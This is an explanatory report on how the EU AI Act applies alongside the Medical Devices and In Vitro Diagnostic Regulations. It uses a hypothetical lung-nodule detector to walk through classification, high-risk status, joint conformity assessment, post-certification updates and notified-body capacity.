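# How the EU AI Act applies together with the Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostic Regulations

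## How medical AI came under two EU laws, 2017 to 2024

In the European Union, most software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose or treat patients must satisfy both the 2017 laws on medical products and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024 (European Union, 2024). The AI Act leaves the medical rules in place and relies on how they classify products. A medical AI product counts as "high-risk" mainly when the medical rules already require an outside check before sale. High-risk products must meet the AI Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

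### Devices, risk classes and notified bodies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation or MDR, covers instruments, implants, software and other articles that a manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation or IVDR, covers tests on samples taken from the body. The European Commission (2025) gives influenza and HIV tests, gene mutation tests and blood grouping as examples. Under both laws, the manufacturer's label, instructions and sales material establish the product's "intended purpose", which determines which law applies and how strictly.

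The rules are stricter for products in higher risk classes. The MDR has four classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III, and the IVDR has four, from A (lowest) to D. A product's class determines its conformity assessment, the procedure that shows before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. In the lowest classes the manufacturer usually does this alone, which is called self-certification. It compiles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product.

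For products in higher risk classes, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The product cannot go on sale without the notified body's certificate. MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, describes the notified body's work as auditing the company's quality management system, reviewing the technical documentation, and carrying out inspections. Both groups consist of member-state representatives, and their guidance is not legally binding. The manufacturer makes the first decision on the product's class, and the Finnish medicines agency Fimea tells software makers that they are responsible for assessing and classifying their products.

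### A lung-nodule detector under Rule 11

In a hypothetical example, a company sells hospitals a program that reads chest CT scans and flags possible lung nodules, small growths that are usually harmless but occasionally early cancer. A radiologist looks at the flagged spots and decides whether the patient needs a follow-up scan or a biopsy.

Not all hospital software is a medical device, so that comes first. The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) lays out five steps for deciding:

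1. The product has to be software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data.
2. If it merely drives another device, or is an accessory to one, it follows a separate path.
3. It has to do more with the data than store, transmit, losslessly compress or simply search it.
4. It has to act for the benefit of individual patients, which rules out population statistics and medical atlases.
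5. It has to have a medical purpose of its own.

The nodule program clearly has a medical purpose, since one of the MDCG's examples of such a purpose is software that searches an image for findings in support of a diagnosis. Invoicing and staff-planning programs do not have one. The MDCG states that the risk of harm from a malfunction is not a criterion for whether software is a device, and risk is considered only when determining the device's class.

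For software, the class usually comes from Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR, which has three branches:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
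- All other software is in class I.

According to *Software under the medical devices regulations*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the MDCG reads the monitoring branch as a special rule for software that only monitors, because most monitoring software also informs a medical decision and so falls under the first branch. Software under the first branch is never in class I, however minor the decision it informs.

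That is why most diagnostic or treatment software needs a notified body. Software mostly produces information rather than acting on the patient directly, and if its purpose is medical, somebody will probably use that information to diagnose or treat. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, drew the same conclusion in *Software as Medical Device in Europe*, expecting a significant portion of stand-alone medical software to fall into classes IIa to III. But the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, warned that Rule 11 could further undermine Europe's capacity to innovate.

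Little software remains in class I. When the MDCG revised its software guidance in June 2025, it added a class I example, an app that turns symbols the user selects into spoken language. OpenRegulatory, a compliance firm for medical software companies, suggested that people with cerebral palsy were likely users, but doubted that the app sounded like a medical device and complained that the example had little to do with the medical apps companies sell. If the app included a small machine-learning model to predict the next symbol, it would stay in class I because it would not inform diagnosis or treatment, and its maker could certify it without a notified body.

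The nodule program is at least class IIa, and arguably higher. A missed nodule can delay cancer treatment by months and cause a serious, perhaps irreversible, deterioration in the patient's health, so the wording of Rule 11 alone would support IIb or even III. A company has a better case for a lower class if it sells the program only as a second check after the radiologist has read the scan unaided. IIb is a reasonable guess. The choice among the three classes doesn't matter for the AI Act, because all of them need a notified body.

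If the radiologist then orders a biopsy and a second company's software examines digital images of the tissue for tumour cells, the IVDR applies and Rule 11 does not, because the software is examining a specimen from the body. This is so even though the disease is the same and the kind of algorithm very likely is too. Under the IVDR's own classification rules, class A covers laboratory instruments, general laboratory products and sample containers. Class C includes tests for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer, and class D includes tests such as those that screen donated blood for transmissible infections. Class B is mostly for products that fit none of the other classes. The tissue software belongs in class C, so it also needs a notified body.

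### Why the AI Act sits on top of product law

The EU regulates many products, from toys to lifts, on a common template called the New Legislative Framework. Each law sets essential requirements, technical standards fill in the detail, and the CE marking shows that the product complies. Several such laws can apply to one product, and the manufacturer may sell it only if it meets all of them. The EU built the AI Act's rules for AI in products on this template so that the AI requirements would become part of a procedure manufacturers already had to follow.

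The AI Act applies alongside product laws such as the MDR because, according to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open the law), product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. A device can therefore meet every requirement of the MDR and still carry hazards that nobody has checked; medical devices are one of the two examples in the text. The legislators also wanted to protect fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, as well as health and safety. They therefore chose to have the different laws apply together, which recital 64 calls "simultaneous and complementary application". To limit the burden on companies, Article 8(2) lets them include the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation in the files and procedures that product law already requires.

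The AI Act adds little to the existing rules on risk management but more on training data. The EU's 2017 device regulations already required makers to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" over the device's whole lifecycle, and Article 9 of the AI Act uses the same phrase. The order of remedies is also nearly the same. Makers must first design the risk out, then protect against what is left, then inform and train the user. On data, the MDR requires the nodule company to show with clinical evidence that its program works on the patients it is meant for. Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the scans used to train the program, which must be sufficiently representative and which the company must examine for bias. In addition, the AI Act requires automatic logs and a design that lets a person oversee the system and disregard its output.

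### The two-part test

These requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, and for products the definition is in Article 6(1). An AI system is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex I of the AI Act, or the provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
2. That product has to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party under the Annex I law before it goes on the market or into service.

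The AI Act calls the company responsible for a system the "provider", normally the same company that the MDR calls the manufacturer. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger health or safety, a definition that the EU narrowed in 2026. A learned alarm inside a ventilator would be an example. The nodule program meets the first condition without being a safety component, because it is itself a medical device and the MDR is in Annex I. It also meets the second, because devices in class IIa and above require a notified body, so it is high-risk. The tissue software is high-risk for the same reasons under the IVDR. The speech app meets only the first condition.

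The AI Act uses the device class assigned under the MDR or IVDR and does not change it. A class IIa device that is high-risk under the AI Act remains class IIa and undergoes the same medical conformity assessment. Recital 51 states this specifically for the MDR and IVDR, because both require third-party assessment of medium-risk as well as high-risk products. The AI Act's "high-risk" category therefore includes devices that a medical regulator would consider medium-risk.

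The AI Act covers medical devices in Annex I, points 11 and 12. Some summaries wrongly put them in Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and marking exams, perhaps because Annex III includes emergency patient triage. According to the MDCG, Annex I alone should prevail for a triage system that is also high-risk as a medical device, so that the conformity assessment follows the medical device procedure.

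### Which classes are high-risk

The MDCG applied the test class by class in MDCG 2025-6. It calls the list non-exhaustive.

| Device | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products | Yes, with an exception | Yes, with an exception |
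| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a health institution makes for its own use, under Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR | No | No |

The two columns match in every row because a device meets the first condition by being a device. Annex XVI of the MDR lists products that resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and liposuction equipment. The exception is for the non-invasive ones in class I. Of the special cases within class I, only the measuring function could matter to an app, because software is neither sterile nor a surgical instrument.

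The MDCG writes that most medical AI is in at least class IIa or class B, and the law firm Taylor Wessing says the "vast majority" of AI devices need a notified body. Neither gives a count, but the claim is plausible given the minimum class set by Rule 11.

As the last row of the table shows, if a university hospital writes its own nodule detector and uses it only in-house, no notified body reviews it and it is not high-risk, although it may run on the same scans and have the same potential for harm as a commercial program. To qualify for this exemption, the hospital must, among other things, justify why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs, which would be hard to do for nodule detection if good products were on sale. The MDCG was evidently uneasy about the exemption, since it referred to the inherent risks of in-house medical AI and promised further guidance.

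Parts of the AI Act still apply to products outside the high-risk group. The Article 5 bans on certain AI practices cover both the hospital's detector and the speech app. The Article 50 transparency duties also apply if the system is of a kind they cover, such as one that talks directly with people. A class I device can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III.

### What industry asked for before 2024

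COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT companies, published a long legal analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation*, in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. COCIR stated its demands most clearly in an undated leaflet from the drafting period, *Impact of proposed AIA on patients, clinicians, and medical device industry*. It wanted legislators to move the device regulations to Section B of the annex (then numbered Annex II), where the high-risk requirements apply to products only indirectly. It also wanted the missing AI requirements added to the MDR and IVDR, and detailed guidance from the MDCG.

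In this campaign leaflet, COCIR predicted that compliance costs would rise by 30 to 40 per cent and that conformity assessment of AI devices would take three times as long as in the United States, but it did not show how it calculated either figure. It also complained that the draft treated nearly all medical software as high-risk, "even a digital thermometer's fever alert". The adopted law probably does not cover an alert that sounds at a fixed temperature, because it defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs. The broader complaint was reasonable, at least for software that uses AI. COCIR accepted that the AI Act filled a gap in device law on data and data governance, but objected to filling it with a second law that had its own definitions.

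COCIR and MedTech Europe, the other large trade body, called the amendments made during the negotiations a step in the right direction but warned that the two sets of rules could still conflict (Medtech Insight, *Industry Welcomes Changes To EU AI Act, But Fears Of Overlap Remain*).

The AI Act lists the MDR and IVDR in Section A of Annex I, which is for laws based on the New Legislative Framework, rather than in Section B. The EU reserved Section B for sectors such as aviation, cars, ships and railways, where it wanted to leave the existing authorities and approval systems undisturbed. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 6(1) and the obligations that depend on it were to apply from 2 August 2027, but the EU has since moved that date to 2 August 2028.

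## The June 2025 guidance and the single conformity assessment

MDCG 2025-6 is the main official explanation of how the device laws and the AI Act apply together. The MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board issued it on 19 June 2025, and it is also numbered AIB 2025-1 because both groups endorsed it. It contains 36 questions and answers, written mainly for manufacturers, notified bodies and national authorities, and uses the term "medical device AI" (MDAI) for AI systems with a medical purpose.

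Only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law, so a notified body could in principle depart from the guidance. Probably few will, because the member states that endorsed it also designate and supervise the notified bodies, and because the European Commission's *Guidance* page describes MDCG documents as a common understanding of how the device laws should apply in practice.

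Both groups start from the AI Act's principle of simultaneous and complementary application. The German industry association Pharma Deutschland has a May 2025 draft of *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)* on its website, with tracked changes and comments by Commission staff. There, the drafters changed the wording from the EU's approach to product law "calls for" simultaneous application to the approach "means" simultaneous application. This small edit makes joint application harder to treat as a mere aspiration.

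The groups promised to update their answers continuously, but do not seem to have done so since the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. In August 2026, OpenRegulatory still listed the June 2025 version as current, with the old starting date of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has made several of the answers out of date, most importantly the one on devices already on sale.

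### The nodule program in the joint procedure

Article 43(3) of the AI Act requires the provider to follow the product law's conformity assessment procedure and makes the AI Act's requirements part of that assessment. The MDCG applies this to medical AI in its answer to Question 27. The nodule company therefore makes one application to one notified body, under the MDR procedure for its device's class, assumed here to be IIb.

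The company starts with the quality management system that the MDR already requires, which is its written procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring its product. Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen aspects that such a system must cover, and a device maker will have dealt with many of them, such as risk management and testing. Articles 8(2) and 17(3) let it add the rest to its existing system. The nodule company would need new procedures for selecting scans, checking them for bias, keeping logs and designing the radiologist's oversight of the program.

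The manufacturer then draws up a single set of technical documentation. The MDR requires it to cover the software, its architecture, how it processes data and how the manufacturer manages risk. The AI Act adds the key design choices, the training, validation and test data, and the computing resources used for development. Once the Commission has produced a simplified form, smaller companies may use it for the AI Act's part, and notified bodies must accept it.

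The notified body audits the quality system and reviews the documentation against both laws. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, it can also have full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it, and it can demand further tests or carry them out itself. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model and its parameters. If the AI system fails the assessment because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again. The 2024 version of Article 43(3) did not list Annex VII's provisions on assessing and periodically checking the quality system. The European Parliament and Council added them in 2026.

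Before it issues a certificate, a notified body reviews only a sample of the files for class IIa and IIb devices. For class IIb it reviews at least one representative device in each generic device group, and for class IIa at least one in each broader category. The MDCG confirmed that the same sampling applies to the documentation the AI Act requires. If the company sold four similar programs, the notified body might examine the training data of only one before certifying all four. This saves much work, but device law groups products by purpose and technology, and two programs in the same group may have been trained on very different scans.

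When the assessment succeeds, the company signs one EU declaration of conformity covering both laws and puts one CE marking on the program. The declaration must include the AI system's name and type, and any other reference needed to identify and trace it.

### What the AI Act adds

The table summarises a comparison that the MDCG spreads over many answers. The right-hand column applies only to high-risk devices. Pharma Deutschland's copy of the draft often applied these duties to medical device AI in general, which could have misled the maker of a class I product such as the speech app. The final text adds "high-risk" in most of those places.

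| Subject | MDR and IVDR | Added by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Data and bias | Robust clinical data, representative of the intended use | Quality rules for training, validation and test data; steps to find, prevent and reduce bias |
| Logging | Traceability of each device through the supply chain | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime |
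| Transparency | Instructions on purpose, operation, limitations and risks | A design that lets deployers interpret the output correctly |
| Human oversight | Safe design and usability; no separate requirement | Built-in means for a person to supervise and intervene |
| Accuracy and robustness | Verification, validation and clinical or performance evaluation | Testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
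| Cybersecurity | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against attacks on training data and models |
| Monitoring after sale | Surveillance and reporting of adverse events | Continued compliance with the AI Act; interaction with other AI systems |

Data governance is probably the largest addition, because the AI Act also covers the scans used for training. The MDCG wants the data to reflect the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, geographical location and medical condition. The nodule company therefore has to find these details for the patients in its training scans, and a hospital archive may not contain all of them.

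Checking for bias can also require sensitive personal data, such as patients' ethnicity when the company tests whether the program misses more nodules in one ethnic group. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council inserted in 2026 to replace a similar rule in Article 10, allows the company to use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must secure the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

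The AI Act adds little to the company's incident reporting. If the program contributes to a patient's death, the company reports this under the MDR. For medical devices, Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits incident reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights law, so the company does not report the same injury twice.

Human oversight overlaps with existing risk management, and the MDCG accepts that a design measure such as a stop button can be part of it. OpenRegulatory warns that a stop button alone is not enough, and that manufacturers should plan who can override the system and what training that person needs. Overriding a nodule detector is fairly simple, because the radiologist can ignore a flagged spot, but stopping a surgical robot halfway through a critical step might injure the patient. The May draft advised against designs that allow human intervention in critical parts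 of an operation if this would leave the patient at risk. The final version limits that advice to highly autonomous surgical systems, but it is still hard to reconcile with the preceding answer, in which the MDCG asks for designs that allow human intervention in critical decisions.

The right-hand column may become shorter because the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. These acts must specify where the AI Act's requirements can be limited because a product law already gives equivalent protection.

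### Using clinical evidence for both laws

"Clinical evaluation" is the MDR's term for the systematic assessment of evidence that a device works on patients, and the IVDR's equivalent is "performance evaluation". The AI Act uses neither term, but a single study can often supply evidence for both the AI Act and the applicable device regulation.

Suppose the nodule company tests its program on 2,000 scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The proportion of nodules found and the number of false alarms are clinical results under the MDR and accuracy results under the AI Act. If the company breaks them down by age, sex and ethnicity, it also has evidence on bias. It could have radiologists read the scans with and without the program, which would show how often they reject its false alarms and so whether their oversight works. The company still needs separate evidence of where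 the training scans came from, whether the logs record the right events, and whether an attacker could tamper with the model.

The MDCG also expects validation to include verifying that the system does not infringe fundamental rights, but it does not explain how. Comparing error rates between groups of patients would be a sensible first check for discrimination, though the guidance gives a notified body used to clinical statistics little help in deciding how much verification is enough.

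A trial on patients before certification, which the MDR calls a clinical investigation, counts as real-world testing under the AI Act. When the MDCG wrote its guidance, the AI Act's rules on such testing, in Article 60, covered only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council have since extended those rules to products such as medical devices, but the existing laws on testing those products still apply. It is unclear whether a hospital trial of the nodule program now needs an AI Act testing plan as well as the plan that device law requires.

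### Updates after certification

Under the MDR, the notified body must approve a change to a certified device if the change could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. Manufacturers usually call this a significant change. The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification", which the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The MDCG calls substantial modification an "autonomous concept" and has put off deciding how it relates to changes under device law until the Commission issues general guidelines. Until then, manufacturers have to apply both tests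 to every update.

The two tests will often give the same result. Selling the nodule program to detect emphysema as well would change its intended purpose and meet both tests, while correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would meet neither. The results could differ if the company cut back the program's logs to save storage. The program would still detect nodules just as accurately, so the MDR might not require approval for the change, but the program might no longer comply with the AI Act.

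Retraining is more difficult because it can improve the program on average but make it worse for some patients. The AI Act allows the company to plan such changes in advance. In its original application, the company could state that it will retrain the program every six months on new scans, and specify how it will test each version and what results a version must achieve before release. If the notified body approves the plan, later updates within it are not substantial modifications. The MDCG adds that they should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR or IVDR either. This helps manufacturers, but the device laws contain no equivalent rule and the guidance is not binding.

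Article 43(4) mentions advance planning only for systems that continue to learn after sale. The company more likely retrains the nodule program itself and keeps it fixed between releases. The program probably benefits from advance planning anyway, because the definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes for every kind of system. The MDCG expects to base more detailed guidance on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum.

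### Devices already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before their starting date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The MDCG's answer to Question 31 greatly narrowed this exemption by relying on the general principle in EU product law that a company places each individual unit on the market, not the model as a whole. Under this reading, a copy sold after the starting date would have to comply, even if the company had been selling identical copies for years.

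The European Parliament and Council rejected that reading in recital 39 of the 2026 amendment. If the company has lawfully sold at least one unit before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without further certification under the AI Act, as long as the design doesn't change. A nodule program launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor's program launched a month later would have to meet them from the start.

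The advantage may not last long for software that needs regular updates, because the first significant design change after the starting date brings in the full set of requirements, including the conformity assessment. The AI Act does not define "significant change", the term used in Article 111(2), which is different from "substantial modification".

Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities also have a later deadline. They must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system's design never changes. Many European hospitals are public, but the MDCG did not discuss whether they count as public authorities. If they do, most makers of hospital software would have no more than two extra years.

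### What hospitals have to do

Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses the nodule program is its "deployer". The MDR defines the "user" as the healthcare professional or lay person who uses the device, and the MDCG warns against treating the two terms as equivalent. The hospital therefore has the deployer's duties under the AI Act, even though the radiologist is the user under the MDR.

Article 26 of the AI Act contains most of those duties, which start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The hospital must use the program according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the program's purpose, so it should not run children's scans through software intended for adults. It must monitor how the program performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.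 If it suspects a risk to patients, it must stop using the program and tell the manufacturer and the authorities.

Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain Annex III systems. This requirement does not apply to the nodule program, which is high-risk only through Annex I.

Hospitals already have a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, whether or not a system is high-risk. In 2025 the MDCG described this duty as ensuring "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council weakened it a year later. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The MDCG also addressed whether manufacturers must define minimum AI training for radiologists and medical physicists. It answered that manufacturers must ensure training where appropriate,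 but did not specify a minimum.

### Questions the guidance leaves open

Data governance is the most important unfinished part of the guidance because it is where the AI Act adds most. The MDCG repeats the requirements of Article 10 but postpones explaining how they apply specifically to medical devices until the Commission has adopted general guidelines. The May draft went a little further by distinguishing devices with a broad purpose, which would need data covering all the populations and conditions claimed, from devices for a specific group of patients. Its sentence about training data for the second group is incomplete. The final version drops the distinction and requires training data that represent the intended patients.

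The groups also left it unclear how far a manufacturer must explain how its model works internally. A question about "transparency and explainability" in Pharma Deutschland's copy of the draft refers to "transparency and for MDAI" in the published version, apparently because someone deleted "explainability" and missed the "and". But the next answers still describe explainability as a binding obligation and require deployers to be able to understand the system's logic. The nodule company can give radiologists error rates and mark the suspicious spot on the scan, but it may be unable to explain why a neural network flagged one shadow and ignored another. Article 13 of the AI Act requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, which suggests that the error rates and the marking could be enough.

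Another deleted passage dealt with AI that is only a safety component of a device, such as a machine-learning alarm in a ventilator. The passage compared such AI to software that drives or influences a medical device, and suggested that it might qualify as an accessory. The final text instead refers to guidelines that the Commission was still preparing.

The European Parliament and Council have set deadlines for some of the missing guidance. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on fitting the AI Act's requirements into existing risk and quality systems. By 2 September 2027, it must publish guidance with a template for the post-market monitoring plan. A company that waits for both will have eleven months left before the high-risk rules apply to medical devices.

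## Notified-body capacity and the cost of double compliance, 2025 to 2026

The joint procedure works only if a notified body is authorised to check compliance with both laws. A national authority grants this authorisation, called designation, under each law after assessing the organisation. In early 2026 the EU had 53 notified bodies for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, and probably none of them had yet been designated under the AI Act.

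### Why a device designation is not enough

A notified body for devices must meet the requirements in Annex VII of the MDR or the IVDR, as the European Commission (2026) restates in the recitals of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977. Both annexes date from 2017 and deal with devices. An assessor who has reviewed imaging software for ten years can probably judge a clinical study of the nodule program, but no authority had to check whether that assessor could judge how the company chose and labelled its training scans.

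Articles 28 to 31 of the AI Act set up a separate designation for notified bodies. Each member state names a notifying authority, which assesses and monitors notified bodies. An organisation applies to the authority in its own country and lists the types of AI system it wants to assess. If it meets the requirements of Article 31, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the organisation holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other documents.

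Article 43(3) offers device notified bodies a shortcut. They may assess high-risk AI without this designation if an authority has already checked, as part of their designation under device law, that they meet four paragraphs of Article 31:

- Paragraph 4 requires independence from the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system.
- Paragraph 5 bars the organisation and its staff from designing, selling or using the systems they assess, and from related consultancy.
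- Paragraph 10 requires professional integrity and competence in the specific field.
- Paragraph 11 requires enough permanent staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and computing, and of the AI Act's own requirements.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 should cause little trouble because device law has similar rules on independence, but paragraph 11 is difficult. The European Parliament and Council tightened the wording in 2026, and the assessment behind a notified body's existing notification must now provide the evidence that the body meets all four paragraphs. It is hard to see how that assessment could show knowledge of the AI Act's requirements if an authority designated the body in 2020, four years before the Act became law.

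The people needed to assess medical AI may already work at MDR notified bodies. In *Simplification* (2025), the German medical technology association BVMed counted 51 of these bodies and noted that almost all were authorised for the device codes covering medical software. But those codes don't distinguish machine-learning models from simpler software such as dosage calculators.

Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, warned in May 2026 that a "de novo designation" under the AI Act might be unavoidable, meaning its members would have to apply afresh instead of relying on the shortcut. It expected designation procedures to begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, possibly in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half before August 2028 to designate the notified bodies and then assess the devices. Team-NB considered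 the one-year postponement too short because legislators had left almost two years largely unused.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The main simplification for notified bodies is the new Article 28(8), which lets an organisation apply for designation under the AI Act and a product law together and go through one assessment. Organisations that already hold a device designation can use the same procedure to add designation under the AI Act.

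However, the single application is available only where the product law provides for one. The MDR and IVDR, as adopted in 2017, have their own designation procedures and do not mention the AI Act, which was adopted in 2024. Until the EU supplies the rest of the procedure, device notified bodies can make little practical use of their right to a single application.

Some of the other changes do not depend on the MDR or IVDR:

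- An organisation designated under several laws in Section A of Annex I applies only once under the AI Act, and the resulting designation covers all of those laws. This helps the 18 notified bodies that work under both the MDR and the IVDR.
- Notified bodies can reuse documents and certificates from their existing designations.

The European Parliament and Council also require device notified bodies that use the shortcut to apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. It is unclear whether they can keep assessing AI systems after that date. Recital 18 describes the power to do so as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would then expire in late January 2028, six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to devices, and would benefit only manufacturers that wanted their AI assessed early. Article 43(3) sets only the deadline for applying and does not end the power on that date.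 On that reading, a notified body could continue its assessments while the authority considered its application. This makes more sense as a transitional rule, and the article carries more legal weight than the recital, but a cautious notified body would want the European Commission to confirm it. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on the competences and designation of these bodies.

Each designation will cover only specified kinds of AI. The new Annex XIV contains codes for the product law and for the technology, and a body applying for designation must specify which codes it wants. For the nodule program, a notified body would need AIP 0111, for AI under the MDR, and AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. For the tissue software, it would need AIP 0112, for AI under the IVDR, and the same technology code. If the nodule company added a generative model to draft the radiologist's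 report, it would probably also need a notified body with AIH 0301. This system protects against assessors working outside their expertise, but any one manufacturer will have fewer bodies to choose from than the total number designated.

### How much capacity there is

The best figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which reports a Commission-funded survey that all 53 notified bodies answered. It gives totals from each body's designation to 28 February 2026, using designation dates from the Commission's public register (NANDO, now part of the Single Market Compliance Space).

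| | MDR | IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| Designated notified bodies | 52 | 19 |
| Applications received | 31,902 | 3,723 |
| Contracts signed | 20,698 | 1,813 |
| Certificates issued | 18,239 | 2,342 |
| Applications refused | 989 | 145 |
| Most common time from contract to a quality-system certificate | 13–18 months (62% of bodies) | 13–18 months (50% of bodies) |
| Most common time when a product certificate is also needed | 13–18 months (51% of bodies) | 13–18 months (67% of bodies) |

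The number of notified bodies has grown from 39 in March 2023, and the number working under the IVDR has almost doubled from 10. The percentages in the table are shares of notified bodies, not of certificates, so large and small bodies count equally. As a class IIb device, the nodule program would normally need only the quality-system certificate. For products that also need their own certificate under the MDR, such as class III devices, 31 per cent of bodies reported times of 19 to 24 months, and another 10 per cent reported more than two years.

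The survey does not separately count pending applications or AI devices. Subtracting certificates from applications, which gives almost 13,700 for the MDR, does not measure the backlog. The applications include those that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and nearly 10,000 were for changes to existing certificates. One application can also lead to several certificates.

Notified bodies are issuing fewer MDR certificates, though probably not because they lack capacity. Yearly figures can be calculated from the running totals in Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), which covers 41 of the notified bodies. They issued about 4,800 MDR certificates in 2024 and about 4,300 in 2025, while applications fell faster, from about 6,400 to 5,000. Manufacturers may be offering fewer products. *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, published by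 RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission. The study found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges because of the complexity of the device laws.

The reasons notified bodies gave for refusing MDR applications are also evidence against a general shortage. A lack of their own resources accounted for about 6 per cent of these reasons. The most common was that the device lay outside the body's designation (30 per cent), followed by an incomplete application (25 per cent). Only 14 of the 52 bodies considered more than half of the submissions they received to be complete, so manufacturers cause part of the delay. Refusals are an imperfect measure of capacity, since an overloaded body can accept an application and let it wait.

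There are too few authorised assessors for AI, and the shortage could be severe even if device capacity is adequate. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the AI Act. If designation procedures begin only in 2027, presumably no device notified bodies had been designated under the Act when Team-NB repeated its warning in May 2026. Some countries were still setting up the authorities that would designate them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, was still updating its list of national authorities in June.

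If designation procedures open in February 2027 and take nine months, a notified body could start its first AI assessments in November 2027, nine months before the rules apply in August 2028. Most bodies take longer than that to issue an ordinary quality-system certificate. Extending an existing certificate should be faster than issuing a new one. Devices already on sale can stay on the market while their design remains unchanged, so demand for assessments in August 2028 would be well below the total number of AI devices. Companies launching a new product that autumn, or making a significant change to an existing one, are the most exposed to delays.

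They would also compete for assessors with makers of older devices. According to the European Commission, the MDR's transitional periods end on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the device's risk class, and the AI rules start between those dates. The Commission attributes earlier extensions of these periods partly to notified bodies' limited capacity and partly to manufacturers' lack of preparation. Both problems could easily recur.

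### Time limits for notified bodies

Implementing Regulation 2026/977 aims to make device assessments more predictable. According to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*, the Commission acted because notified bodies interpreted the procedures in the MDR and IVDR differently. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and closed the consultation in January 2026.

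The regulation begins with the price quotation, for which a manufacturer must give the notified body a standard set of information and the notified body must state more clearly what its estimate covers. The Commission wants this exchange to prevent applications from being rejected later because they are incomplete or outside the body's designation, the two most common reasons for rejection in the survey.

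The regulation also sets time limits for the stages of an assessment, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*. One limit covers reviewing the application and signing the contract, which under the MDR took less than two months in 65 per cent of cases but more than three months in 18 per cent.

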